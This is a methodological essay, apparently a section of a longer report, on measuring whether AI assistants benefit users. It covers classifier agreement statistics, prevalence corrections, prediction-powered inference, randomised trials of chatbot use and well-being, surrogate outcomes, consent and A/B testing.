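### When 90% agreement means little

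Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even if the classifier misses every case it is meant to detect. Suppose a reader and a model each check the same 100 conversations for distress. If the reader finds distress in five and the model finds it in none, they still agree on 95% of the conversations.

| | Model: distress | Model: no distress |
|---|---|---|
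| Reader: distress | 0 | 5 |
| Reader: no distress | 5 | 90 |

They agree on 90 conversations, but they never both label the same conversation as showing distress. Cohen's kappa makes this problem visible by correcting for the agreement expected by chance. PARADISE uses the same formula to measure task success.

Each rater answers "distress" 5% of the time. If they answered independently, both would say "distress" in 0.25% of conversations and "no distress" in 90.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If each rater had answered "distress" half the time and they had still disagreed on ten conversations, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

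Some studies report both raw agreement and kappa. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language model judged whether chatbot replies broke rules in a rubric. They agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 54%.

Anthropic reports only raw agreement for its study of emotional conversations. Human raters and Claude agreed 89.8% of the time on whether Claude had pushed back against the user. But Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. If pushback was equally rare in the validation sample, a classifier that always answered "no" would have agreed with the human raters at least as often. The sample came from people who had sent feedback or reported bugs, and they may have met more pushback, so the classifier could be better than this comparison suggests. Readers would need a table of counts like the one above to tell.

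Kappa also depends on how hard the cases are for people. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. A model's yes-or-no judgments matched the most common human label 93% of the time when all five agreed, but only about 76% when no more than two did. All five agreed on only a quarter of the turns. Researchers who drop disputed cases will therefore report higher accuracy than the classifier achieves on ordinary conversations.

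A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked annotators which of two dialogues would satisfy the user more. The annotators agreed with the model judges in 59% of ratings (κ = 0.34) but with one another in only 47% (κ = 0.19). This doesn't mean that the models understood users better, because a judge who always gives the typical answer will match most people fairly often, while two people with different quirks will often disagree. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, similarly warns about comparing a model with the average of several experts, because averaging removes each expert's quirks.

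### Readers and models can make the same mistake

Human reviewers and models judge the same text, so they can agree and both be wrong about the user. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), reviewers treated thanks as a sign of satisfaction, and their judgments matched a model's in over 87% of cases. If a programmer wrote "thanks" out of politeness and then gave up, the reviewer and the model could both record a satisfied user, which would raise the agreement rate even though both were wrong.

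*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared emotion labels from readers and language models with the writers' own. In the study, 123 people supplied a total of 729 of their own social media posts and marked the emotions they had expressed, choosing from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post.

Kappa between the writers' labels and the majority label from either the human readers or the models ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, and they matched the writers somewhat better (an average F1 of 0.40, compared with about 0.3 for people). Even so, the models' agreement with one another greatly overstated how accurately they identified what the writers meant. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the writers were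 labelling posts up to a year old. Chats also contain more context than a single post.

Anthropic's sentiment classifier was much less accurate on tweets than on film reviews, and its accuracy on film reviews is even weaker evidence of how it would perform on chats. A reviewer sets out to express an opinion, while someone chatting with an assistant usually wants something done and may show feeling only in passing, so chats may contain many more neutral or ambiguous messages. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on 27 classification tasks in 11 datasets, in which performance depended on both the task and the dataset. The researchers who conducted it concluded that each use needs its own comparison with human labels.

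### A judge that matched people and missed failure

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested satisfaction judges against actual task success. It used a benchmark in which one model plays a customer, another plays a shop or airline agent, and mostly automatic checks determine whether the agent did what the customer needed. Three people rated 150 of the transcripts without knowing whether the task had succeeded.

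Two language models reproduced human readers' satisfaction ratings with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, about as well as the readers agreed with one another. But the task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the readers rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfying rating did not help predict whether the task had succeeded.

The researchers also ran a known-change test, in which they handicapped an agent with settings such as tight step limits but left its instructions unchanged. Its success score fell from 0.66 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while satisfaction ratings barely changed. One transcript stopped mid-task, yet human raters gave it 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating for any of the degraded versions.

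A judge given the task and the agent's actions did better, with its score falling from 0.54 to 0.21 as the agent got worse. In a larger set of conversations, 20% of those it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of the whole set. The extra evidence seems to have helped more than a stronger model would have. The gap between satisfaction and success may be smaller with real customers, who have more reason than simulated ones to complain when a refund doesn't arrive.

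Researchers can build a similar test for mood. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 people each had 12 customer-service chats with what they believed was a chatbot. Student workers secretly wrote the replies, with instructions to steer each chat towards a negative, neutral or positive ending. A sentiment classifier should score the positive group highest and the negative group lowest. Participants may not have felt as intended, but they also labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first chat, which provides a check.

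For the tenant's letter, an analyst could replace the wrong 14-day deadline with the correct 30-day one and leave her thanks unchanged. A good task-success classifier should then give a higher score, while the estimate of her satisfaction should stay about the same. The analyst could then restore the mistake and delete the thanks, which should change the satisfaction estimate but not the task-success score.

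### Counting a rare event

Even a classifier that passes these tests can give a badly wrong total when the event is rare. Suppose 0.15% of conversations involve a crisis, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a million conversations, it would produce these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No crisis | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
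| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.13% of conversations, but only 12% of those flags are correct. A company that reported 1.13% as the crisis rate would overstate the true rate more than sevenfold.

If the company knows the error rates, it can correct the total with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

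Here that gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001335 ÷ 0.89, or 0.15%. The numerator removes the expected false alarms from the flagged rate, and the denominator adjusts for the cases the classifier missed.

The correction recovers the right answer only because the example uses the exact specificity. If the company believes specificity is 98.9%, the corrected rate falls to about 0.04%. At 99.1% it rises to 0.26%, and at 98.8% it is below zero, which is impossible. Nearly all of the flags are false alarms, so a small error in estimating their number can exceed the number of correct flags.

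Measuring specificity that precisely takes many human labels. With labels for 1,000 conversations that don't involve a crisis, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take nearly 40,000 labels.

Correcting for a classifier's errors can produce rates below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero and calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling both the data and the error rates. Treating the error rates as exact would make the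 intervals much too narrow.

The formula also can't recover cases from a classifier that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The paper also warns against mixing units, because an error rate measured per conversation can't correct a flagged rate measured per message.

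### Correcting common outcomes

The correction is less sensitive to classifier errors when an outcome is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges, using the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If that judge measured satisfaction, it would classify 60% of users as satisfied when 50% were, and 84% when 90% were. It therefore overstates low rates and understates high ones, and a real improvement of 40 points appears as 24 points.

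Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a judge like this, a few hundred human labels can narrow a confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points. That may be precise enough for a satisfaction rate, but it would be useless for a crisis rate of 0.15%. They also recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more of whichever kind of case contributes more uncertainty.

### Prediction-powered inference

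Another method measures the classifier's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine labels with a small set that has both machine and human labels:

estimate = average machine label in the large set − average of (machine label − human label) in the small set

Suppose a classifier labels 70% of 100,000 users as satisfied. Researchers then survey 500 of these users, chosen at random, and all of them answer. The classifier had labelled 355 of the 500 (71%) as satisfied, but only 300 (60%) say they were. The classifier's rate is 11 points too high in the survey sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 users is 70 − 11 = 59%.

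The gain in precision depends on how well the machine labels predict the human ones. If the classifier and the users agree in 405 of the 500 cases, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the survey alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces the margin further by giving the machine labels less weight when they are less accurate. In this example, the margin falls to about 3.4 points, roughly what a survey of 785 users would give without a classifier. Researchers can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate in advance how many human labels they need.

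*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate remains unbiased even if the classifier is biased. But the basic method requires the 500 surveyed users to be a random sample of the population being studied, and people who answer surveys rarely are. The researchers must also finalize the classifier's prompt before looking at the survey answers. If they keep rewriting the prompt until the labels match those answers, they will underestimate the classifier's error and need a new sample.

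The human labels must also measure user benefit. If readers label the 500 conversations, the method estimates how readers would have labeled all 100,000, including their mistakes about polite but dissatisfied users.

Random sampling works poorly for rare events, because 500 random conversations would contain fewer than one crisis on average. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes how to focus human effort on more informative cases and still produce valid confidence intervals. The analyst gives those cases a higher chance of selection, then adjusts the weights to compensate.

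Missed cases remain a problem even with this approach. Suppose people check 1,000 of the 11,335 flagged conversations in the crisis example and confirm 12%. The flagged group contributes about 0.135 percentage points to the overall rate. They also check 1,000 unflagged conversations and probably find no crises, since there are only 150 among nearly a million. Finding none rules out a rate above about 0.3% in that group with 95% confidence, so the overall rate could still be around 0.43%, nearly three times the true figure. Checking conversations that the classifier nearly flagged would find more of the missed cases, provided those cases tend to score higher than other unflagged conversations.

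### Choosing a correction for conversation logs

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that a classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the human-labelled sample and the full data, but it allows the proportion of true cases to differ. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate under that kind of shift, while prediction-powered inference does not. If the labelled sample is random, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen.

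Labeled conversations often come from people who agreed to share their chats. If these people differ from other users only in being distressed less often, Rogan-Gladen can still work. But if they also write about distress more openly, the classifier will be more sensitive in their chats than in everyone else's, and both methods will give wrong estimates. Analysts who can't rule this out should report a range of corrected rates under different assumptions about sensitivity.

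The assumption of constant error rates can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises a judge's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by the model Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models on these questions produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

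Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a correction, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error. Even with a high J, the correction can be unreliable for rare events. The crisis classifier has a J of 0.89, but underestimating its specificity by 0.1 percentage points would still cut the corrected rate by about three-quarters.

### How a validated classifier goes wrong

A validation result applies to the exact prompt that was tested, because a small change in wording can alter a classifier's errors. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to stand in for people who judged design recommendations. At first, the model gave a positive verdict in 43% of the cases where people gave a negative one. After the researchers added one sentence to the prompt encouraging conservative judgments, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

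Replacing the model also changes the classifier. In the same study, switching to GPT-5.5 raised kappa to 0.59. Even an improvement can create a false trend, however. If a new model raised the crisis classifier's specificity from 99% to 99.5%, the flagged rate would fall from 1.13% to 0.63%, and crises would appear to have nearly halved.

To prevent this, the company can fix the classifier's model version for the length of a study. When it has to switch versions, it can run both on the same conversations and measure the difference. It should also keep a set of human-labelled conversations for repeated testing, with the consent of the people who wrote them. Bodhwani and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the configuration changes, rather than on a fixed schedule.

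Overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups. Li and colleagues found that human readers matched writers' own labels better when reader and writer shared an age group, gender and race. Telling the models about the writer's background helped only slightly. All the writers were in the United States, so the study doesn't show how errors vary between countries or languages.

Differences in a classifier's error rates across languages can look like differences between users. Suppose 0.15% of conversations in each of two languages involve a crisis, and the classifier's sensitivity is 90% in both. If its specificity is 99% in the first language and 97% in the second, it will flag 1.13% of conversations in the first and 3.13% in the second. A report that didn't give error rates for each language would make speakers of the second seem nearly three times as likely to be in crisis.

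A model may also favour assistants from its own family. Bodhwani and colleagues measured a preference of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), however, found no evidence of a strong preference when GPT-4o judged emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues. In the catalogue study, the judge's average error was nearly the same on items from its own vendor's model as on items from other vendors' models. But that judge chose matching entries from a catalogue, which left less room for preference than rating the quality of replies would.

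This possible bias matters for Sharma and colleagues' study, which used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge whether Claude had distorted users' beliefs. It probably matters less when a classifier only decides whether a user mentioned feeling lonely. Checking the labels with another company's model would help, but sending it private conversations creates a new risk. Analysts could use conversations people have agreed to share, or run an open model on their own computers, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

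Human labels can have a related bias. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict, which can make people more likely to agree with it. People who label a validation set should not see the classifier's answer until they have given their own.

### A minimum reporting list

A published figure from a classifier should come with at least the following information:

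- **Target and unit.** What the score is meant to measure, and whether each label applies to a message, a conversation or a user.
- **Classifier.** The exact prompt, model version and settings, the dates of use, and any changes during the study.
- **Trusted labels.** Who supplied them, what evidence they had, and whether they could see the classifier's answer.
- **Hardest test.** Which of the four tests the classifier has faced, with failures as well as successes.
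- **Agreement.** The full table of counts, kappa, and how well people agreed with one another, including on disputed cases.
- **Error rates.** Sensitivity and specificity, with the number of human-labelled cases and non-cases behind each.
- **Validation sample.** How the researchers chose it, and how it differs from the conversations they want to describe.
- **Results.** The raw rate, the corrected rate, the correction method, and a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the classifier's errors.
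- **Groups.** Error rates by language and by any group that the study compares, or a statement that nobody measured them.
- **Model family.** Whether the classifier and the assistant come from the same company, and how the results change with a different judge.

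## From a score to a claim that the assistant caused the benefit

Even a perfectly accurate classifier can't show whether an assistant caused a benefit. If 70% of users end their conversations satisfied, some of them might have been just as satisfied with a simpler assistant or a search engine. A causal claim compares what happened to users with what would have happened to them without that assistant, but a log records only what happened.

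### Three different comparisons

For one person, the effect of a conversation is a subtraction:

effect = outcome with the answer they got − outcome with the alternative

Nobody experiences both the assistant's help and the alternative to it, so researchers compare group averages. The result depends on which alternative they choose. Suppose a tenant's deposit was $900, her filing fee was $50, and a letter with the right deadline would have recovered the deposit.

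| Alternative | What would have happened | Effect of the real conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer: the same assistant gives the right deadline | She recovers $900 and pays no fee | −$950 |
| Another model, which makes the same mistake | She loses the $50 fee | $0 |
| No assistant, and she gives up on the deposit | She recovers nothing and pays nothing | −$50 |

A developer choosing between two replies needs to compare how users fare after each reply, and one choosing between two models needs to compare how they fare with each model. A company that says its assistant benefits people needs to compare how users fare with the assistant and without it. A new model can score higher than the old one on every measure while both leave users worse off than they would have been with no assistant.

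### Why voice chats looked more emotional

In ChatGPT's logs, most of the emotional classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones, but Phang and colleagues found no clear difference between the two in a randomised trial.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial for 28 days, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Each participant got a ChatGPT account set to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The researchers also assigned each participant personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine conditions. Participants had to use the account for at least five minutes a day.

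Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, so each group should have contained a similar share of people looking for comfort. The classifiers for the assistant's own messages fired more often in text than in either voice. The engaging voice showed more emotional cues than the neutral one, but its users did not clearly show more of them in return.

Self-selection could produce the whole gap in the logs, because the people who choose voice may already differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users want comfort, and a classifier fires in half of their conversations and 2% of everyone else's, whether they speak or type. If 60 of the comfort-seekers and 90 of the others choose voice, the classifier fires in 21% of voice conversations and 4% of text ones, so voice conversations look five times as emotional even though voice has no effect on anyone.

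The trial does not completely rule out an effect of voice. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, many had to discuss topics they had not chosen, and those assigned to voice could still type. Voice might intensify conversations for people who choose it, even if it does little for volunteers randomly assigned to it.

### What the trial found about well-being

The trial measured its main outcomes with questionnaires about loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but socialised less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot if they ran the trial again.

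A later experiment shows why such a comparison group matters. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Both groups later reported less problematic use than at the start. Without the one-day group, the researchers might have attributed the entire decline to the two weeks without AI assistants.

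The results for the assigned conditions depend on the analysis. According to the first reports, voice users ended the month less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent as much time on ChatGPT. The revised paper by Fang and colleagues reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The revised result is safer to use because holding time constant can undo the randomisation. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but encourages sociable people to talk for longer. Heavy voice users will then include many sociable people, while heavy text users will mostly be lonely, so voice will seem to protect against loneliness when people with equal use are compared.

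The clearest pattern was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. The heaviest users socialised less, became more dependent and reported more problematic use. But the researchers did not assign how much people used ChatGPT, and a participant who broke up with a partner in the second week might have gone out less and talked to ChatGPT more without either causing the other.

Three correlations from the trial seem to conflict.

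| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Socialising at the start, and time spent on ChatGPT | −0.09 |
| Time spent on ChatGPT, and change in socialising | −0.217 |
| Socialising at the start, and change in socialising | −0.069 |

People who socialised little at the start used ChatGPT more, and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end. It would seem to follow that those who started low declined most, yet they tended to improve. (The paper's text labels the third figure as the correlation between usage and change, apparently by mistake.)

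The three correlations are compatible because the first two imply only a weak link, through heavier use, between a low start and a decline. Their product is about +0.02, and regression to the mean, which pushes the other way, could easily outweigh it. Adjusting for the starting level still leaves a correlation of about −0.22 between use and change in socialising, so a low start does not explain why heavy users declined, though events during the month could.

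### People who leave before the measurement

A comparison can also fail because some people are missing from it. Suppose an assistant helps 50 of 100 users, whose expressed sentiment rises by 0.2, and fails the other 50, whose sentiment falls by 0.2. The true average shift is zero. But 30 of the people it failed leave before they reach the minimum conversation length, so the analyst sees only 70 conversations:

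(50 × 0.2 + 20 × −0.2) ÷ 70 = +0.09

The average is wrong even though the classifier scored every conversation correctly. The same problem can bias a randomised experiment. If a second version of the assistant helps just as many people but keeps the disappointed ones from leaving, its measured average will be zero, and the version that drove people away will appear better.

Analysts should count everyone who started and report early departures as a separate outcome. They can also calculate how the average would change if those who left had improved, stayed the same or got worse.

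Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for the OpenAI and MIT trial finished it, so the results describe people willing to complete a month of daily tasks and questionnaires. If one condition bored or upset people more than the others, the groups that remained may no longer be comparable.

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The bonuses may explain the gap, since the 14-day group could earn $80 and the one-day group $5.71. The 14-day group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's. By a rough calculation, dropout alone could produce that difference if the missing one-day participants had ended about 0.39 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed (0.10 ÷ 0.257), which is a large but possible gap. The researchers also reweighted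 the data for uneven dropout and got similar results.

### Assigning the answer, the model or no assistant

Random assignment deals with self-selection because chance, not the user, decides who gets what. It still relies on people receiving what they were assigned, staying in the study long enough to be measured, and not affecting one another's outcomes.

Researchers can study the effect of a different answer by varying a single reply. De Freitas and colleagues did this by randomizing how an AI companion responded to a goodbye. This design isolates the effect of one reply well, but only on outcomes that a single reply can plausibly change.

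Studies of another model need more time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They adjusted the warmth in equal steps by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

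People felt about 2.5 points better after conversations with the warmer versions than with the colder ones, allowing for their mood beforehand. After a month, there was no detectable difference in emotional health (combining depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (combining loneliness and social connection).

This shows that warmth made no clear difference to health. Talking to AI may still have made one, because every version could have helped or harmed people equally. To test this, Kirk and colleagues compared participants with a separate group who had only one conversation, but they did not assign people to the two groups at random.

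An assistant's manner can please users and still affect their lives outside the chat. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to use one of three versions of GPT-4o, or no AI, for three weeks. One version affirmed whatever the user thought, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user. People with the affirming version felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

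A classifier that reads only the chats would score the affirming version higher. The drop in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. The drop is also relative to the neutral version, so it does not show that affirming AI is worse than no AI.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues does address the third comparison. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Besides becoming less lonely, the 14-day group saw more people in person than the one-day group did. The researchers found no significant difference in emotional state or working hours.

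Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. In a log, the same requests would look like successful tasks with no emotional content, and no classifier would detect the loss of a conversation with another person.

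The result is limited because participants knew what they were giving up, and all of them had agreed to do it for $40 a week, so the sample excludes the people who value AI most. Losing a tool that has become a habit may also affect people differently from never having had it.

"No assistant" can also mean several things. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot each day with people who played word games, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. Because both groups spent a similar amount of time on their activity, the comparison measures what the chatbot adds beyond a daily activity, but it doesn't establish what people would have done with that time if they hadn't been assigned one.

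### When chance did not decide

Companies often have to learn from changes that nobody randomised. In a staggered rollout, a feature reaches some users earlier than others, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose an assistant gains a memory feature in Spain in March and in Portugal in June. Between February and April, the satisfaction rate rises from 60% to 66% in Spain and from 62% to 65% in Portugal. The estimated effect is:

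(66 − 60) − (65 − 62) = 3 percentage points

This subtraction removes fixed differences between the countries and changes that affect both. It assumes that satisfaction would have risen equally in both without the feature. An exam season in only one of them would break that assumption, as would an influx of new users attracted by the feature. Analysts can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. If they did, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

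Companies rarely roll out features in a random order. OpenAI first offered Advanced Voice Mode only on mobile devices, so a comparison of people with and without it would partly have been a comparison of phone and desktop users. A company can avoid this problem by randomizing who gets the feature first.

Comparing a person with themselves over time removes differences that stay constant, such as a habit of saying thank you, but not the effects of changes in the person's life. This is why Phang and colleagues could not explain the rise in emotional cues among some heavy users.

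Randomising the order of the experiences helps. In a further study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to the affirming, neutral and challenging versions, unlabelled and in random order. Afterwards, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming version. The first conversation could have affected reactions to the next two, but the version people tried first had no detectable advantage. This design suits immediate reactions but not learning or loneliness, because a person can't undo what they learned or a month of company before trying the next version.

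Another check uses a control outcome, which the assistant should not affect but hidden differences between users would. To test whether voice makes people emotional, an analyst could look at typed conversations from before voice existed. If people who later used voice already triggered the classifiers more often than other users, voice can't have caused that part of the gap between the groups. Finding no difference in a control outcome is reassuring only if the hidden difference would have affected that outcome.

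In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the warmer versions of the chatbot as more likeable and engaging but not as more helpful. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.22 points on a 100-point scale, so participants were probably not just giving higher marks for everything to a chatbot they liked. Helpfulness is an imperfect control, however, because warmth could actually change how helpful an assistant is.

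### Using short-term scores to predict later outcomes

Experiments that last for months are expensive, so companies look for a surrogate, a short-term measure that can stand in for a long-term outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the usual method, called a surrogate index. Analysts use earlier data with both short-term scores and the later outcome to build a model that predicts the outcome from the scores. They then run a short experiment, apply the model to each user's short-term scores, and compare the two groups' average predicted outcomes.

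*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this method:

- *Surrogacy.* Once the analyst knows the short-term scores, knowing which version a person used adds no information about the later outcome. The assumption fails if a version affects people in some way that the scores miss.
- *Comparability.* The relationship between the scores and the outcome is the same in the earlier data as in the new experiment.

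The results from Kirk and colleagues show how surrogacy can fail. Suppose that, in earlier data, people whose mood after a chat was 10 points higher scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on emotional health a month later. The warmer versions' 2.5-point advantage in mood would then predict a gain of 0.10 standard deviations, but the trial's estimate was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05). In the earlier data, emotionally healthier people might have been in better moods whatever assistant they used.

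An effect on one measure also may not last. The simplest surrogate for a later effect is the early effect on the same measure. In the first session, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. A company that tested each version for one day would have overestimated the warmer versions' lasting advantage.

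Acting on advice may be no better a surrogate for benefit than mood, even though it takes place outside the chat. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but this did not improve their well-being.

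Surrogates have worked better where companies can observe the later outcome many times. According to *PROXIMA* (2026), a 2023 evaluation of 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test groups found that predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with the 63-day results in 95% of cases. But precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about a fifth of the changes that passed on the early data would not have passed on the later data. Overall agreement can be high when most changes make little difference either way.

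An AI company usually can't repeat this exercise from its logs, because they don't contain the later outcome. It would first need past experiments with follow-up surveys, exam results or similar records. A classifier also adds a step, because its score must track how the user felt that day, and that feeling must track how the user fares later. An error in either step can reverse the conclusion. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) discusses a similar pair of steps for simulated users, whose clicks must stand in for real users' clicks, which must in turn stand in for long-term outcomes.

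### Consent to experiments on emotions

The most informative experiments deliberately change how people feel, or withhold something they rely on. Phang and colleagues argue that a platform's users should know about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in to it, especially when researchers are looking for harm. They therefore recruited paid volunteers for the trial instead of experimenting on ordinary ChatGPT users. An ethics board approved the study, and participants explicitly consented to having their individual data analyzed.

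A company that often changes its assistant's tone without asking users can reasonably defend running routine tests without asking them either. If it is willing to release either of two versions, giving each to a random half of users exposes them to no more risk than giving one to everybody. This defence doesn't cover a version that exists only to find out whether it makes people dependent, or a test on people whom a classifier has flagged as distressed. Leaving distress out of the measured outcomes makes harm harder to find without making the test safer.

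Researchers can obtain consent without telling people which version they will get. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, consenting participants did not know whether their chatbot would affirm or challenge them. The researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. That made the test more informative but raised the risk to participants, so a general agreement to "chat with an AI" would do little to protect them. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout their month-long trial. Researchers can also screen out people in crisis, set rules in advance for stopping early, and explain the experiment afterwards.

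People who opt in to a study may use the assistant differently from everyone else, so the results may not apply to other users. Few of the people who depend on an assistant every night may agree to lose it for two weeks, and those who do may be the ones who find it easiest. Researchers could offer these nightly users a smaller change, such as a less affirming version for a few days, with the right to switch back at any time. This would reveal less about life without the assistant, but the study would include the people for whom the answer matters most.

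## Comparing versions of a deployed model

Companies replace the model behind an assistant every few months and want to know whether the new version helps users more. The simplest method is to compare average classifier scores from the month before a release with those from the month after. The average can change even if the new version helps each person as much as the old one, because the users, their requests and the time of year also change.

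### A procedure for two versions

1. *Run both versions at once.* The company assigns each user at random to one version and keeps them on it. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes tests of this kind, in which both groups of customers met the same seasonal peaks and marketing campaigns. The researchers also checked that the groups had looked alike before the tests began.
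2. *Freeze the classifier.* The same prompt and model version should score both groups, because classifier drift can look like a change in the assistant. Chen and colleagues used a single model of user ratings for all their comparisons of coding agents.
3. *Compare similar conversations.* Analysts should sort conversations by the user's first message. Later messages depend partly on the assistant, so a chattier version could turn a coding conversation into a personal one.
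4. *Report results by user group.* A gain for programmers can hide a loss for people who want comfort. Analysts should choose the groups in advance, since about one comparison in 20 will look statistically significant by chance.
5. *Calculate uncertainty per user.* Conversations from the same person tend to resemble one another, so ten from one user contain less information than one each from ten users.

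Accounting for correlation between conversations from the same user can change the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose each version has 1,000 users with ten conversations each, and about 70% of conversations end well. If the conversations were independent, the margin of error on the difference between versions would be 1.3 percentage points. If outcomes from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 1.9, to 2.4 points. A two-point gain, which exceeds the first margin, could then be due to chance.

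*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) repeatedly resampled customers at random, keeping all of each customer's conversations, and recalculated the results to see how much they varied. Its eight-day test compared an AI agent with a scripted customer-service bot in about 35,000 conversations. The agent raised the share of automated conversations from 63.3% to 80.8%, but customers' average satisfaction rating was slightly lower.

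The test also recorded whether customers came back, which is closer to measuring benefit because someone whose problem is solved has less reason to return. Repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Repeat contacts within five days fell less, from 42.7% to 39.8%, so the agent may have delayed some problems without solving them.

Chen and colleagues randomised by conversation, so one programmer could use several versions. This works for judging a coding session but not for measuring reliance, which builds up over many conversations.

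Random assignment doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of engaging chatbots, reports randomized tests for every model update, typically with 10% of traffic on each version. The tests measure how many users engage and how much they do so. The second figure covers only the users who engage, and the version can affect who they are. People can also engage more with a version that leaves them worse off.

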